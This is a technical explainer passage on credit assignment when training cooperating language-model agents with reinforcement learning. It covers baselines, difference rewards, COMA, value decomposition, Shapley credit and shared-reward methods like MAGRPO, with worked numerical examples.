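# Credit assignment when training cooperating language-model agents with reinforcement learning

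## What is the credit problem in a team of language models?

Large language models now often work in teams. One model drafts a plan, another carries it out, and a third checks the result. They add their messages to a shared record until one of them produces the final output. The members can be different models or a single model given a different prompt for each role. A role is a position in the team, such as planner, executor, critic or debater, regardless of which model fills it.

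Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and making higher-scoring behaviour more probable. In a team, usually only the final output is scored, for example by whether the answer to a maths problem is right. This single score, called the team reward, arrives after several roles have written several messages, and it does not show which of them helped. The credit assignment problem is working out what each role should learn from the team reward. The problem is older than language models. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative branch of the field by the single joint reward that all agents share.

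A team with two roles is enough to show the difficulty. A planner reads a problem and writes a plan. An executor reads the problem and the plan and writes an answer, which a grader marks 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such a team in many of their experiments in *The Trace Is the State*. The trace of a run is the full record of its messages, tool results and choices about who acts next. A decision point is a place in the trace where one role reads its context and writes one message, so the planner–executor team has two.

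Suppose half of the plans are good and half are bad, and the executor solves the problem 80% of the time from a good plan and 40% of the time from a bad one. The team then succeeds in 60% of its runs. But in 20% of all runs the executor succeeds despite a bad plan, and in 10% it fails despite a good one. Real teams have the same problem. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains a main agent and its subagents to do research together, points out that a successful run may contain misleading reports and a failed run may contain useful evidence.

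### How policy-gradient training works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so it also gives a probability to every whole message, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write h for the context, a for the message and π(a | h) for that probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise J, the average reward:

J = Σ π(a | h) · R(a), summed over all possible messages a.

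Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient of J, the direction in which it rises fastest, is Σ R(a) · ∇π(a | h). Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many messages. However, ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over messages that the model itself would write:

∇J = E( R · ∇log π(a | h) ).

One can estimate an average from samples. The model writes a message, the grader scores it, and the update makes that message more probable in proportion to its reward. Amato presents this algorithm, REINFORCE, as one of the simplest policy-gradient methods.

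Raw rewards make for a jumpy update. With scores of 0 and 1, REINFORCE pushes every correct message up and does nothing at all about the wrong ones, which lose probability only because the correct ones gain it. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the reward to expect in this context. A message that beats expectations then becomes more probable and one that falls short becomes less so. The quantity that the subtraction aims at is the advantage of the message,

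A = E( R | h, a ) − E( R | h ),

the average reward after writing this message minus the average reward in this context whatever the model writes.

Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead uses the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. As *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes it, the trainer samples the group, subtracts the mean from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times. The mean is 0.375, so before the division each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If the eight answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

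The mean that each answer is compared with includes that answer's own score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares this to being graded on a curve that includes your own score. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) fixes this by comparing each answer with the mean of the others only. In the example, a correct answer now has a baseline of 2/7 and an advantage of 0.714, which is 0.625 times 8/7. The factor is the same for every answer in the group, so the two baselines are interchangeable in practice. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies that division as the step that changes the objective, by magnifying the updates from problems where nearly all the answers agree relative to those from problems where they split evenly.

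The simplest way to apply this to a team, called shared reward, is to run the whole team eight times on one problem, compare the eight team rewards, and give every role in a run that run's advantage. This suits the planner because all eight plans respond to the same problem. But the executor works from a different plan in each run, so the comparison reflects the quality of the plans as well as the quality of the executor's own work.

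### The baseline rule

Subtracting something from the reward looks as if it ought to change what the model learns. On average it does not, provided that the baseline b does not depend on the message. The contribution of b to the average update is

E( b · ∇log π(a | h) ) = b · Σ ∇π(a | h) = b · ∇ Σ π(a | h) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible messages add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A bad baseline therefore makes the gradient estimates noisier but doesn't change their average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the message being scored.

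In a team the baseline can itself be random, because it may draw on what other agents wrote. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the condition for that case. For a baseline B and an agent with context h and message a, it is enough that

E( B | h, a ) = E( B | h ).

In words, for someone who already has the context, seeing the agent's message must not change the expected value of the baseline. This also excludes indirect dependence, and in a chain of roles the indirect kind is easy to overlook. The executor's baseline may use the plan, because the plan was already there when the executor began to write. The planner's baseline may not use the executor's answer, because the executor had read the plan and its answer carries traces of it. (Two solvers that work side by side without seeing each other are under no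 such restriction: either one's baseline may use the other's output.)

The running example shows what goes wrong when a baseline depends on the agent's own action. If the baseline is the team's success rate given the plan, it is 0.8 for a good plan and 0.4 for a bad one. This baseline works very well for the executor, but the planner learns nothing from it, because the reward minus the baseline averages zero whether the plan is good or bad.

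### Two tests for an individual signal

A training signal for a single role has to push that role's behavior in the right direction, and it has to be strong enough to detect despite random variation from the other roles. The four kinds of run in the example show that a signal can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The last two columns show each role's advantage, calculated at its own decision point.

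| Plan | Answer | Share of runs | Shared signal (team reward − 0.6) | Planner's advantage | Executor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | right | 40% | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| good | wrong | 10% | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| bad | right | 20% | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| bad | wrong | 30% | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Under shared reward, both roles receive the fourth column. For the planner, that column averages +0.2 over runs with a good plan and −0.2 over runs with a bad one, as it should. For the executor, the gap between a right and a wrong answer to the same plan is 1 in both the shared column and its own, so the direction is correct there too. However, the planner's signal has the wrong sign in 30% of runs, and five sixths of that signal's variance comes from the executor.

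Ben-Gal and Tong call a signal gradient-correct if the average update it produces equals the gradient of the team's expected reward. Shared reward is gradient-correct, and by the baseline rule so is shared reward minus any permitted baseline. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, give an older condition for large collections of simple learning agents. They call a system factored if, with everything else fixed, a change in one agent's action raises that agent's individual reward exactly when it raises the team reward. Giving every agent the team reward trivially satisfies this condition. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, describe another reward that satisfies it, the difference utility, which is the team reward minus any quantity that the agent's own action cannot affect.

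The two conditions overlap but differ, because factoredness concerns rankings and gradient-correctness concerns averages. Suppose the grader gives partial marks between 0 and 1, and a role trains on the square of the team reward. Squaring preserves every ranking, so the reward is factored. But a message that always leads to a team reward of 0.6 earns the role 0.36, while one that leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability earns it 0.5 on average. Training would therefore favour the second message, although it lowers the team's average reward from 0.6 to 0.5.

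Local rewards, which score a role on its own work, can fail more plainly. For example, a team's members might search for findings in parallel and submit the union of their claims, which is graded by F1 score. F1 is twice the number of true claims divided by the sum of the number of distinct claims and the number of findings that exist, so it penalises both false claims and missed findings. Suppose there are four findings and one member has already reported two of them. If the other member repeats the same two, its own F1 is 0.67 and the team's stays at 0.67. If it instead reports only one new finding, its own F1 is 0.40 and the team's rises to 0.86, so a member trained on its own score learns to repeat claims. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, analyse a task of this kind and prove that one more claim raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being true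 exceeds half the current F1. After the second member reports its one new finding, that threshold is 20% for its own score and 43% for the team's, so adding another new claim that is 30% likely to be true raises the member's expected F1 but lowers the team's.

Making the individual rewards add up to the team reward does not help. Wolpert and colleagues tested this on the bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one night of the week to go out and a night is most valuable when six people attend. In one version, only one night counts. If that night's value is split equally among those who attend, a seventh person lowers the total from 15.45 to 15.26 under their formula but receives 2.18, compared with nothing for staying away. Too many agents therefore attend, and in the experiments the team performed poorly under this rule and got worse over time.

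Ben-Gal and Tong find a similar fault in a rule that seems natural for language models. A router chooses between the answers of two agents, and only the agent whose answer it deploys receives the reward. If the router chooses the first agent 80% of the time and both answers are correct, removing the first agent would not reduce the team's reward, yet the rule gives that agent 0.8 on average. They prove that training with this rule raises an agent's own expected reward and that the training's bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

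The reason to look beyond shared reward is noise. Wolpert and Tumer describe the agent's difficulty as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, because many other agents also affect the team reward and each agent's own effect is hard to make out. They compare the team reward to stock options, which align an employee with the company but guide behaviour better in a small firm than in a large one. In the bar problem with one night that counts, agents that received the plain team reward reached the optimum after 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents that received a difference reward (the team reward minus what the team would have earned without the agent). When all seven nights counted, the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the difference reward.

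Those ratios come from 168 very simple learners, whereas in a planner–executor team only one other agent adds noise to each agent's reward. Shared reward has also done well in classical multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that agents with shared parameters, trained on the team reward alone, matched more elaborate credit methods on the field's StarCraft benchmarks. For signals of the form reward minus baseline, Ben-Gal and Tong show that the noise in the update is the sum of the noise that no baseline can remove, a term for how far the chosen baseline is from the best one, and the error from estimating the signal. An individual signal is therefore worth using only if its better baseline removes more noise than estimating the signal adds.

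A related worry is free-riding, in which a role receives reward for team successes it contributed little to. If the executor starts to ignore the plan, every plan has an advantage of zero and the planner's updates average to zero, but under shared reward the planner still receives a positive signal each time the executor does well. In the union task of He and colleagues, a member whose claims are all false receives the same team reward as the members who found everything.

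### What is different about text

Classical multi-agent methods assume conditions that a team of language models does not meet. In the standard setting Amato describes, each agent has a finite list of actions and all agents act at the same time. A common design is a network that outputs a value for every action in one pass. With a dozen possible moves, it is then easy to estimate what the agent would have earned on average had it moved differently. But a message of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^1000 possible forms. As Chen and colleagues put it, alternatives to a whole message can be sampled but not enumerated, so any average over them relies on a small sample.

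The roles also act in sequence and read each other's output. In the bar problem, Wolpert and colleagues could remove one agent's choice from the attendance list and recalculate the reward while keeping everyone else's choices fixed. But removing the plan changes what the executor reads, so the executor's original answer is poor evidence of what it would have written without the plan or with a different one. The only direct way to find out is to run the executor again.

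Rerunning a team of language models to find each agent's contribution costs money. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rerunning altered systems becomes both expensive and unstable in large workflows. Chen and colleagues build on an advantage of text, which is that researchers can resume a run from any decision point if the trace contains everything the later roles read. Returning to an earlier moment in a physical environment is difficult or impossible. The workflows they study also have only 2 to 10 decision points, since each decision is a whole message.

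There is a separate credit problem within the planner's message. If the plan has an advantage of, say, +0.2, GRPO applies +0.2 to each of its tokens, both in the sentence that contained the key idea and in the filler around it. Methods that score individual tokens or reasoning steps try to assign credit more precisely within a message, but they don't determine how much of the team's success is due to the planner and how much to the executor. Solving either problem doesn't solve the other. The two problems remain separate even when one model fills both roles. Its parameters then receive the updates from both, but the plan and the solution are still two messages, written in two contexts, each with its own advantage.

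So far researchers have worked mostly on credit within a single model's output. Zhang's survey, which covers January 2024 to July 2026, counts 56 methods whose main contribution is assigning credit. Of these, 21 concern the reasoning of one model, and 31 concern agents that use tools over many turns or a mixture of settings. Only 4 are multi-agent: M-GRPO, SHARP, MAPPA and Dr. MAS. This count is somewhat low because Zhang classifies C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, as spanning settings. He also does not claim that his search was systematic. He checked how 27 of the agentic, mixed and multi-agent papers reported their results, and found evidence of repeated training runs in 9 of them.

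## How did earlier multi-agent learning assign credit?

Before language models worked in teams, researchers had developed four main ways of giving each agent its own credit: difference rewards, counterfactual baselines, value decomposition and the Shapley value. The agents in this research were routers, game units and simulated robots, which chose from a short list of actions and mostly acted at the same time.

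A small team of that kind is enough to compare the methods. A planner picks a good plan half the time, and an executor works carefully 80% of the time. They choose simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice. The team earns a reward of 1 if the plan is good and the execution is careful, and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had done something else:

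D_i = R(a_i, a_−i) − R(c_i, a_−i).

Here a_i is agent i's action, a_−i denotes the other agents' actions, and c_i is a default action that replaces a_i. The second term doesn't depend on a_i, so the reward is factored. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film, because the default is often a null action, which amounts to removing the agent.

The choice of default matters a great deal. If the default in the example is to supply no plan, and the team earns nothing without one, the second term is always 0 and the planner's difference reward is just the team reward. The same is true for the executor, so both roles receive the full point for every success, and the planner's signal is as noisy as before. Wolpert and Tumer found that a default close to the agent's average behaviour almost always gave far better results than the null action. In their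 bar problem, an agent's choice is a row of numbers with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the rest. They could therefore substitute an artificial agent that attends a fraction of every night, but written plans can't be averaged this way.

One can also average the rewards instead of the actions. The aristocrat utility subtracts the reward that the agent would earn on average under its own policy π_i, with the others' actions held fixed:

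AU_i = R(a_i, a_−i) − Σ_b π_i(b) · R(b, a_−i).

Wolpert and Tumer derive this utility as the least noisy of the difference utilities, under approximations they consider usually harmless. They measure noise by opacity, the ratio of the reward's sensitivity to the other agents' moves to its sensitivity to the agent's own. They also describe a self-consistency problem. An agent that receives a new reward changes its behaviour, which changes the average in the formula, so the reward is out of date as soon as the agent starts to learn from it. Using a fixed default instead of the average avoids this problem.

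In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) combined the aristocrat utility with REINFORCE. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, computes this utility at every step of an episode and scales the update for each action by the sum of the utilities from that step onward, with later steps counting for less. This requires a known reward formula. When the formula is unknown, they train a network to predict the reward for any combination of actions and query it once for each action the agent could have taken.

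They tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid, in one task where agents spread out over landmarks and another where predators keep a randomly moving prey in sight. The version with the exact formula learned good policies at every team size. The version with the learned reward did nearly as well in the predator task, but did worse in the landmark task as the team grew. In that task, the network's predictions were less accurate for combinations of positions and actions that the agents rarely produced, and difference rewards depend on those predictions.

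Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. The proof works for single-step tasks, but for longer tasks it treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's action, although the later terms depend on states that the action helped to bring about. Those terms cancel the later rewards on average, because at each later step the agent draws its action from the same policy that the baseline averages over, whatever it did earlier. On average, then, an action gets credit only for the reward of its own step. This may do little harm on the grid, where agents can earn reward at every step, but a planner whose plan is rewarded only after the executor has finished would learn nothing.

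### Counterfactual baselines

A difference reward needs a separate simulation for every agent, and some environments can't repeat a moment exactly. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, faced this in the video game StarCraft and replaced the simulations with a learned critic. Their method, COMA, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from state s if the agents now take the joint action a and then follow their policies. The advantage of agent i is

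A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) · Q(s, (b, a_−i)).

The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which is the expected team reward when agent i's action is redrawn and the other agents' actions at that step stay fixed. It has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but Q includes the rewards of later steps. COMA also avoids the self-consistency problem, because it uses the average only as a baseline for the current update. The agents choose simultaneously, so the others' actions give no further information about agent i's action, and by the baseline rule, subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update.

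The critic's design reduces the computation needed. For five agents with ten actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns ten values, one for each action available to the agent being evaluated, so a single pass produces all the action values needed for the sum.

In the planner–executor example, the planner's baseline is 0.5 when the execution is careful and 0 when it is careless. The executor's baseline is 0.8 when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad.

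| Plan | Execution | Share of runs | Team reward | Shared signal (team reward − 0.4) | Planner's counterfactual advantage | Executor's counterfactual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | careful | 40% | 1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| good | careless | 10% | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| bad | careful | 40% | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| bad | careless | 10% | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When a good plan is carefully executed, the counterfactual baseline gives the planner more credit than the executor because good plans are rarer than careful execution. When a bad plan is carefully executed, shared reward gives both roles −0.4, whereas the counterfactual baseline gives the planner −0.5 and the executor 0, since the executor could not have made the run succeed. Each action's average credit is the same under both rules: +0.4 for a good plan, −0.4 for a bad plan, +0.1 for careful execution, and −0.4 for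 careless execution.

So the two rules differ only in noise, and neither is less noisy for both roles. An update multiplies the signal by ∇log π, which is larger for rarer actions. If a single parameter, the log-odds, controls each role's choice, the counterfactual baseline halves the variance of the planner's update, from 0.020 to 0.010, but raises the executor's from 0.022 to 0.035. The executor's variance rises because a large signal falls on a rare action in the 10% of runs where it is careless with a good plan. After a good plan, the baseline with the least variance for the executor would be 0.2, and the shared baseline of 0.4 is closer to that than COMA's 0.8. COMA's baseline therefore isn't guaranteed to reduce variance for every agent, although Foerster and colleagues describe it as reducing variance.

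COMA's counterfactual baseline raised the win rate on all four of the small StarCraft battle maps tested. The researchers gave each unit its own policy and a restricted view, and trained every method 35 times on each map. One comparison method used the same kind of critic but subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value, so the counterfactual baseline was the only difference. With three marines a side, COMA won 87% of battles and the comparison method won 83%. The figures were 81% and 71% with five marines, 82% and 76% with five wraiths, and 47% and 39% with a mixed team of dragoons and zealots. But on the mixed team, a hand-written rule that made the units advance and concentrate their fire won 63%.

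COMA's weak point is its critic. In Castellini and colleagues' predator task, COMA did worse with five or eight predators than plain REINFORCE on the team reward. They blame inaccurate value estimates, since COMA's baseline needs a value for every action, including those the agents rarely try. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to COMA, because they tuned the learning rates with three agents and kept them for the larger teams.

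### Value decomposition

Difference rewards and COMA calculate each agent's credit explicitly, while value decomposition learns how to divide credit during training. Each agent has its own network, which scores every action the agent could take. A formula combines the scores of the chosen actions into a prediction of the team's total reward, and training reduces the error of that prediction. After training, each agent takes the action its own network scores highest.

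Value decomposition networks (VDN) use a sum:

Q_tot(h, a) = Σ_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).

In a one-step task, training minimises (R − Σ_i Q_i)², which fits only the sum of the Q_i to the reward R. Amato points out that the individual Q_i are not estimates of any agent's expected reward.

For the agents' separate choices to make sense, the best joint action must consist of each agent's individually best action:

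argmax_a Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n)).

This is the Individual-Global-Max condition. A sum always satisfies it, because raising one term never lowers the total. But a sum may not be able to describe the team's actual reward.

The reward table of the planner and executor has a 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three, and no sum of one value for the plan and one for the execution can reproduce it. In such a sum, switching from a bad plan to a good one must add the same amount whether the execution is careful or careless, but here it adds 1 when the execution is careful and 0 when it is careless. If all four cells count equally, the least-squares fit for each cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The average is 0.5 for the good-plan row, 0 for the bad-plan row, 0.5 for the careful column, 0 for the careless column, and 0.25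 overall.

| | Careful execution | Careless execution |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan | reward 1, fit 0.75 | reward 0, fit 0.25 |
| Bad plan | reward 0, fit 0.25 | reward 0, fit −0.25 |

Every predicted value is off by 0.25, and one is negative even though the team can never receive a negative reward. But the highest value is still in the correct cell, so both roles would choose correctly.

The fit also depends on how often each cell occurs. When cells are weighted by their shares of runs in the example, the best additive fit becomes 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.4. Each value is the sum of the average reward of 0.4, a planner's part of +0.4 or −0.4, and an executor's part of +0.1 or −0.4. These parts equal the average advantages of each action in the COMA table. When roles choose independently, an additive fit to their own runs therefore loses the interaction between them but keeps the averages needed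 to compute a policy gradient.

VDN, though, picks the actions with the highest estimated value rather than training with policy gradients, so the misfit can lead to a wrong decision. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a two-step game. One agent's first move selects which of two payoff tables the pair will play. In the first table, every outcome pays 7. The second pays 8 if both agents choose the second action, 1 if only one of them does and 0 if neither does. VDN valued those three outcomes at 6.51, about 2.3 and −1.87 respectively. It therefore rated the second table at about 6.35 and the first at 6.94, so it chose the first and got 7 instead of 8.

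Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a mixing network. The network may combine the agents' values in any way, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

They enforce this by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Another network generates those weights from the game state, so the agents' values can combine differently in different situations. The constraint is enough to satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition, and it still allows many ways of combining the values besides adding them. For example, the planner–executor table fits exactly if a good plan and careful work each have the value 1, their opposites have the value 0, and the total is max(0, Q_planner + Q_executor − 1).

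Monotonic mixing fails when the best action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose the planner and the executor each choose a format, JSON or plain text, without seeing the other's choice, and the team earns 1 if the formats match and 0 otherwise. If the planner's network assigns JSON at least as high a value as plain text, monotonic mixing requires JSON to be at least as good for the team whatever the executor picks. But when the executor picks plain text, JSON earns 0 and plain text earns 1. If the planner's network assigns plain text the higher value, the same contradiction appears when the executor picks JSON.

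An additive fit to this task predicts 0.5 for every pair of formats, so the agents learn nothing from it. With monotonic mixing, two kinds of fit share the smallest possible error. One kind gives a matching pair the highest value. The other gives the highest value to both matching pairs and a mismatched pair, so the agents can settle on formats that get no reward.

Later methods loosen the constraint. Amato describes QPLEX, which can represent any team value that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition. If matching in JSON earned a reward of 1 and matching in plain text earned 0.9, there would be a single best pair, and QPLEX could represent the rewards exactly while both agents preferred JSON. Monotonic mixing still couldn't represent them, because the contradiction doesn't depend on the two rewards being equal.

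### The Shapley value

Difference rewards don't add up to anything in particular. With null defaults, a successful run in the example gives 1 to the planner and 1 to the executor, although the team earned only 1. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. It assembles the team one agent at a time, records how much each agent adds on joining, and averages over all orders of joining. If v(S) is the value of a partial team S, and n is the number of agents, agent i receives

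φ_i = (1/n) Σ_k [1 / C(n−1, k−1)] Σ_S ( v(S) − v(S without i) ),

where k runs from 1 to n, the inner sum covers the partial teams of size k that contain i, and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of such teams.

In a successful run with null defaults, neither role has any value alone. The first to join adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each receives 0.5 when averaged over the two joining orders. The credits sum to the difference between the full team's value and the empty team's. An agent that never adds anything receives 0, and two agents that always add the same amount receive the same credit.

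Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace absent agents' actions with default actions, as in a difference reward, and have a trained critic estimate the value of the resulting joint action. Three agents can join in 6 orders and ten agents in about 3.6 million, although those orders contain only 1,024 different partial teams. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the average over orders from a new random sample of partial teams at each time step. They report better results than earlier methods on StarCraft II, with the largest margins on the hardest scenarios.

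A fair division of reward can still give agents the wrong incentive. With two roles, the planner's Shapley value is the average of what its plan adds alongside the actual executor and what it adds alongside the default one. Suppose one plan earns 0.8 with the actual executor and 0.2 with the default, while another earns 0.6 with both. The first is better for the team, but the second earns the planner 0.1 more credit. A Shapley credit with fixed defaults can therefore fail to be factored, a property the simpler difference reward always has. The problem goes away if the defaults are replaced with samples from the absent agents' own policies. In the example of a good plan with careful execution, the planner then gets 0.45 and the executor 0.15, which add up to the 0.6 by which the run beat the average.

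### Shared reward on StarCraft

The main evidence for COMA, QMIX and Li and colleagues' Shapley method came from StarCraft battles. Agents trained on the team reward alone have matched such methods on benchmarks of this kind. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, and Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the agents' behaviour. They used an ordinary learned baseline and did not estimate any single agent's contribution. Yu and colleagues' variant, MAPPO, gives the baseline network information from the whole team during training. Amato says MAPPO and QPLEX are now more widely used than an improved version of QMIX.

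This weakens the case for individual credit, because it suggests that some of the earlier gains came from compensating for poor optimisation. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a shared critic that estimated only the value of the state trailed COMA by 4 to 17 percentage points. A better optimiser may close that gap without assigning individual credit.

However, the result may not carry over to teams that receive one score at the end. Foerster and colleagues' agents received a reward at every time step, equal to the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, with extra points for each kill and for winning. A unit's well-timed shot therefore affected the reward almost immediately, whereas a planner gets a reward only after the executor finishes, based only on whether the answer was right.

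### What the methods require

| Method | What it needs | Difficulty with written messages |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | A default action, and a reward formula or a simulator that can return to the same moment | An empty message is not a neutral one, and each new outcome may require running other roles again |
| COMA | A value for every action the agent could take, and teammates who choose at the same time | Nobody can list all possible messages, and later roles read earlier ones |
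| VDN and QMIX | Action lists short enough to search for the highest value, and a team value that fits the mixing rule | Nobody can search all possible messages for the best one |
| Shapley value | A default for every agent, and the value of many partial teams | The costs of a difference reward multiply |

Handling the long action list is easier than replacing the critic. Foerster and colleagues suggested estimating the average in COMA's baseline from samples when the actions are continuous, and this also works for text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a counterfactual baseline to image captioning and translation by treating each word position as an agent whose action is a word from the vocabulary. They considered a critic with one output for each possible word impractical and used the sentence's actual reward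 instead.

Their set-up still met the timing assumption because all positions chose their words at once. A trainer could therefore change one word, keep the others fixed and score the new sentence. The new score fairly reflected what would have happened if that position had chosen differently.

In a chain of roles, the executor writes its text in response to the plan it read. Suppose the trainer replaces a plan to factor an equation with a plan to solve it graphically, but keeps the executor's text. The score of the new trace gives little evidence of how good the graphical plan is, because an executor that had read that plan would have written something else.

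The counterfactual baseline gives the planner no learning signal when the grader scores only the executor's answer, as in the planner–executor team described earlier. The baseline is calculated by replacing the plan while holding the executor's answer fixed, so every replacement plan earns the same score as the original. The baseline therefore equals the team reward in every run, and the planner's advantage is always zero.

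COMA's formula holds fixed only the actions that other agents choose at the same step, and Q averages over everything that happens later, so the formula never keeps a teammate's text after changing the message that the teammate was responding to. A planner that writes first has no teammates acting at the same step, so its counterfactual baseline is the average reward for the problem. For an executor that writes last, the plan is already part of the context. Both roles therefore get the ordinary advantage at their own decision points. Using the formula still requires estimating these averages, either by rerunning the executor, probably several times, or by training a critic to predict the outcome from the text of the plan.

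## How well does one reward for every role work?

Giving every role the team reward avoids estimating each role's own advantage, and several early methods for training teams of language models did this or something close to it. Their results show that shared reward can work, but also that it can run into three problems that are easy to confuse. The signal can be noisy, because the other roles' choices also affect the reward. It can be badly scaled, because the trainer normalises a role's rewards with statistics that don't fit that role. Finally, a role can stop affecting the outcome, so even a perfect estimate of its advantage would be zero.

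### Four ways to train on the outcome

*Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CORY, which uses a team to train a single model better. CORY copies the model into a "pioneer", which answers a question, and an "observer", which reads that answer before giving its own. Each copy has its own weights, and its reward is the sum of the two answers' scores minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The copies swap roles from time to time so that each also learns to answer without help, and after training either copy can work alone.

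Ma and colleagues compared CORY with ordinary PPO training of one model on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued the opening words of film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the result was. After 100 rounds of training the two methods scored about the same, but the model trained alone had drifted more than twice as far from the original model. In the second, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters solved school maths problems. The score of the model trained alone peaked after about 50 rounds and then fell, while CORY's was steadier and higher, and the CORY model solved 18% of the test problems at the first attempt. A GPT-2 model with twice as many parameters also drifted when trained alone, so the gain doesn't come just from training more parameters. However, none of the three ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) scored each copy only on its own answer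 while still having one copy read the other's answer and the two swap roles, so the experiments don't show how much the shared reward contributed.

MAGRPO is the plainest version of shared reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own weights and have all the agents respond at the same time, each to its own prompt. The trainer samples a group of G joint responses. If R_t(g) is the sum of the team's rewards from turn t to the end of sample g, every agent's message at that turn gets the advantage

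A_t(g) = R_t(g) − (1/G) Σ R_t(j), summed over the G samples j.

MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the change of objective that the division causes in GRPO. Amato, one of MAGRPO's developers, says its update is the same as an older decentralised policy gradient by Peshkin and colleagues.

In the writing experiments, two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models each wrote half of a joint text. For Reddit posts, one wrote a one-paragraph summary and the other a detailed one. For scientific papers, one wrote the background part of an introduction and the other the part on methods and experiments. A formula scored the two halves together on their lengths, the ratio of those lengths, their shared vocabulary, and their use of transition words. The table gives the total score as a percentage of the maximum.

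| System | Reddit summaries | Paper introductions |
|---|---|---|
| One prompted model | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two prompted agents in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Two prompted agents in sequence | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Two prompted agents, one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| Two agents trained with MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 |

On the summaries, most of the gain came from the length score, which was 25.9% for the parallel agents and 98.7% for the trained agents. Neither agent can satisfy a length ratio on its own, so the two learned to coordinate, although on something simple. The experiment shows that agents can learn from a joint reward. All the comparison systems were untrained and had only minimal instructions, so it doesn't compare a joint reward with other ways of assigning credit.

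MAPoRL trains models to discuss a question, and its rewards are only partly shared. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, have several models answer independently, read each other's answers, and answer again over a fixed number of turns. A verifier, which is a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward at turn t is

[ its own score at t + Σ γ^(u−t) · (average score of all agents at turn u) ] / Σ γ^(u−t).

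The numerator sums over the later turns u, the denominator also includes turn t, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives distant turns less weight. Park and colleagues illustrate the method with three models that score 0.99, 0.51 and 0.18 on the first turn and average 0.58 on the second and 0.94 on the third. Without discounting, the reward for the first model's opening answer is (0.99 + 0.58 + 0.94)/3 = 0.84, and the reward for the third model's is 0.57.

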